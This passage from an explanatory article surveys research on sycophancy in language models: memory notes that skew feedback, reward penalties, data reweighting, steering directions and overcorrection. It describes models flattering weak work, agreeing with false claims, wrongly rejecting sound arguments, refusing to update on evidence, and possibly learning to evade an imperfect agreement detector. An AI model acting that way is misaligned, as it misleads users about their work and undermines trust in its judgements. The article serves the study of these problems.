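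Without notes, the models reported flaws in at most 4% of 40 sound arguments. With notes, Claude Sonnet 5 reported flaws in 64.5% of them, Opus 4.7 in 60.5% and Fable 5 in 53.9%. All five models also gave too little credit to fully correct proofs from mathematics olympiads. The effect on strong proofs was fairly small, at most about a fifth of a category on a four-category scale. When a user's poem was the stronger of a pair, Opus 4.7 preferred it 24% of the time with notes and 55% without.

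The main tests of these notes used only good work, so the results show the harm of severity but not its possible benefit. A model that wrongly rejects half of all sound arguments might also catch more bad ones. The models were also acting on remembered complaints, and a direct request for criticism of one essay might have a milder effect. But the results show that the length of a list of objections isn't evidence that a user's work is weak.

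Liang and colleagues also tested the opposite kind of note, from users who had described a painful event and asked for kindness. These notes raised every model's preference for a user's weaker poem by 26 to 35 percentage points. Sonnet 5 chose the weaker poem 84% of the time, up from 52.5%. The poems hadn't changed, so this is good evidence that information about a user can change a model's judgement of her work. However, the notes recorded what the user wanted, not how much she knew about poetry.

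Less flattering feedback doesn't necessarily lead to better work. In an experiment reported in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026), people revised a piece of writing after getting feedback from one of four AI personas. On a scale from 0 to 5, the writing improved by 0.24 points with the most sycophantic persona and by 0.34 with the objective one. The researchers found no significant difference between the personas after adjusting for first-draft quality and the writing task. People exchanged only about three messages with the AI on each task, so the experiment didn't test how months of flattery would affect someone's writing.

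### Penalising agreement during training

Developers can try to stop training from making a model more agreeable in the first place. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia propose subtracting a penalty, λ, from the reward of every reply that agrees with a user's false claim. The smallest penalty that works is

λ = max(0, (1/β) · ln(m₁/m₀))

As before, β is the optimisation strength, and m₁ and m₀ are the averages of e^(βr) for agreeable and corrective replies. In the earlier example, where training raised agreement with the hydrologist's mistaken claim from 30% to 54%, the penalty is ½ × ln(7.39/2.72), or 0.5. It lowers the reward for agreement from 1.0 to 0.5, the same as the reward for a correction, so the model still agrees 30% of the time after training.

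The penalty doesn't always equal the difference in average rewards. In the example where raters rejected blatant flattery but slightly preferred subtler agreement, agreement had the lower average reward, so a developer who looked only at averages would apply no penalty. The formula gives a penalty of 0.35, which is enough to stop the subtler agreement from becoming more common.

The researchers prove that this correction changes the result of training as little as possible while preventing any rise in agreement. They didn't train a model with it, but they cite Papadatos and Freedman, who found that a similar penalty reduced sycophancy when a reward model chose the best of several replies.

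The penalty only returns agreement to its level before preference training. That may not help much, because *Don't Blame The Preferences* found that models were already at least 92% as sycophantic before this training as after it. Preference training raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. In each model family, the four datasets most strongly associated with sycophancy came from the earlier stage, in which models imitate example conversations. Developers would therefore need to check those examples too.

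The method also depends on detecting agreement and knowing that the claim is false. A model trained against an imperfect detector could learn to agree in ways the detector misses, such as leaving out the strongest objection. For the *Hamlet* essay, developers could penalise high praise for weak work instead, but they would first have to know that the essay was weak. In SyPr's tests, the quality of each contribution was already known, but someone would have to mark a new essay reliably.

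### Changing the data and the raters

Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest auditing preference data for whether the user's claims are valid, then reweighting the data. Suppose that raters prefer agreement 60% of the time when the user is right and 40% when she is wrong, and that users are right in 80% of the data. A reward model that can't distinguish right claims from wrong ones will learn to favour agreement, because raters prefer it in 56% of comparisons. If developers give right and wrong claims equal weight, that figure falls to 50%, and training no longer favours agreement. To reward agreement only when the user is right, the reward model would still have to learn to recognise when she is. The researchers haven't tested the proposal.

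*Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) used artificial examples to train Google's PaLM models not to follow a user's opinion. The training worked best when the researchers left out claims that the model couldn't judge, which suggests that a model has to know the answer before it can learn to keep it when a user disagrees.

But if every example corrects the user, a model might simply learn to disagree. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes training data that avoids this by using each trivia question twice. In one version, the user suggests a wrong answer and the preferred reply corrects her, while in the other she suggests the right answer and the preferred reply agrees. Developers could build similar pairs from strong and weak essays, attributing each essay to a novice in one example and an expert in another. The stated author would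 then not predict whether the preferred reply was praise or criticism.

Using raters who know the subject would address a different cause of the asymmetry. In the earlier model of raters, criticism beat praise in 75% of comparisons inside a rater's field and 40% outside it. If literature teachers rated feedback on essays and hydrologists rated feedback on flood estimates, criticism could win 75% of comparisons in both subjects, which would remove this cause. No published study appears to have compared assistants trained on specialists' ratings of feedback with assistants trained on generalists' ratings. Wen and colleagues' results with programmers suggest that specialists would also need enough time to check the work properly.

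Developers can also replace raters' preferences with written rules, as Anthropic did for relationship advice. But rules can reward agreement too, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues found with their rubric for supportiveness.

### Why reducing agreement may leave praise unchanged

Most of these training methods target agreement with false claims, and praise may need separate treatment. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* compared three behaviours in language models: agreeing with a wrong claim, agreeing with a right one, and praising the user. For each behaviour, the researchers averaged the model's internal activations over examples with the behaviour, then subtracted the average over examples without it. Adding this difference to the activations while the model writes makes the behaviour more common.

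In a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points, averaged over the layers where the researchers applied it. It changed the other two behaviours by at most 1.0 point on average. The direction for praise changed praise by 9.3 points and the others by at most 0.4. The effects were less separate in a smaller Llama model, where the direction for praise changed praise by 38.8 points and another behaviour by 7.9.

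Training a model to stop accepting wrong answers could therefore leave its praise for the *Hamlet* essay unchanged. But the researchers mostly increased sycophantic agreement and praise, because the models in the main experiment rarely showed either to begin with. It's reasonable to infer that reducing one would also leave the other unchanged, but the evidence for that is less direct. The praise also consisted of phrases such as "You are fantastic", added to answers about sums and simple facts whether or not the user deserved it. The experiment didn't test the more specific compliments that models give to essays.

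### When models correct too far

Training a model to resist users can also make it ignore good reasons to change its answer. In *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026) trained four small open models to keep a right answer when the user suggested a wrong one and asked whether they were sure. They then measured how often the models corrected a wrong answer after seeing evidence for the right one.

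After the training, three of the models became less likely to give way on all four sets of factual questions. In nine of those 12 cases, they also became less likely to correct their mistakes when shown evidence. On one set, a Llama model gave way 32.9 percentage points less often, but it used evidence to correct its mistakes about 50 points less often. The fourth model, which had rarely given way before, did so more often. Training for both goals at once worked better, but it still failed to improve both in seven of 16 cases.

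The same Llama model improved on both measures when the questions were about obscure people and things, so the trade-off isn't inevitable. It may also depend on how much a model can write before answering. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that suppressing sycophancy also suppressed self-correction when models couldn't finish their reasoning, but not when they had enough room to reason.

An assistant that resisted objections regardless of their merit would probably harm specialists most, because their objections are more often right. If it wrongly rejected a hydrologist's sound argument about floods and the hydrologist then produced the gauge records, it should change its mind. If it refused, a test that counted only how often it gave way would still rate it highly for independence.

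Newer models may also have learned to resist particular phrases. Parikh found that, compared with when the user asked a neutral question, Claude Fable 5 agreed with her choice 32 percentage points less often when she added "right?" and 14 points more often when she added "maybe?". Across several model families, newer releases resisted "right?" more than older ones. But every model that clearly resisted it agreed at least as often as usual when the user said she had already settled on her choice.

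Parikh's experiment can't show whether training against sycophancy caused this, and it allowed only yes-or-no answers about personal decisions. Despite its title, it didn't ask models to judge papers. If the same pattern extends to feedback, "This essay is good, right?" could get the hydrologist a cooler reply than "I'm happy with this essay. Is it good?", although both tell the assistant what she hopes to hear.
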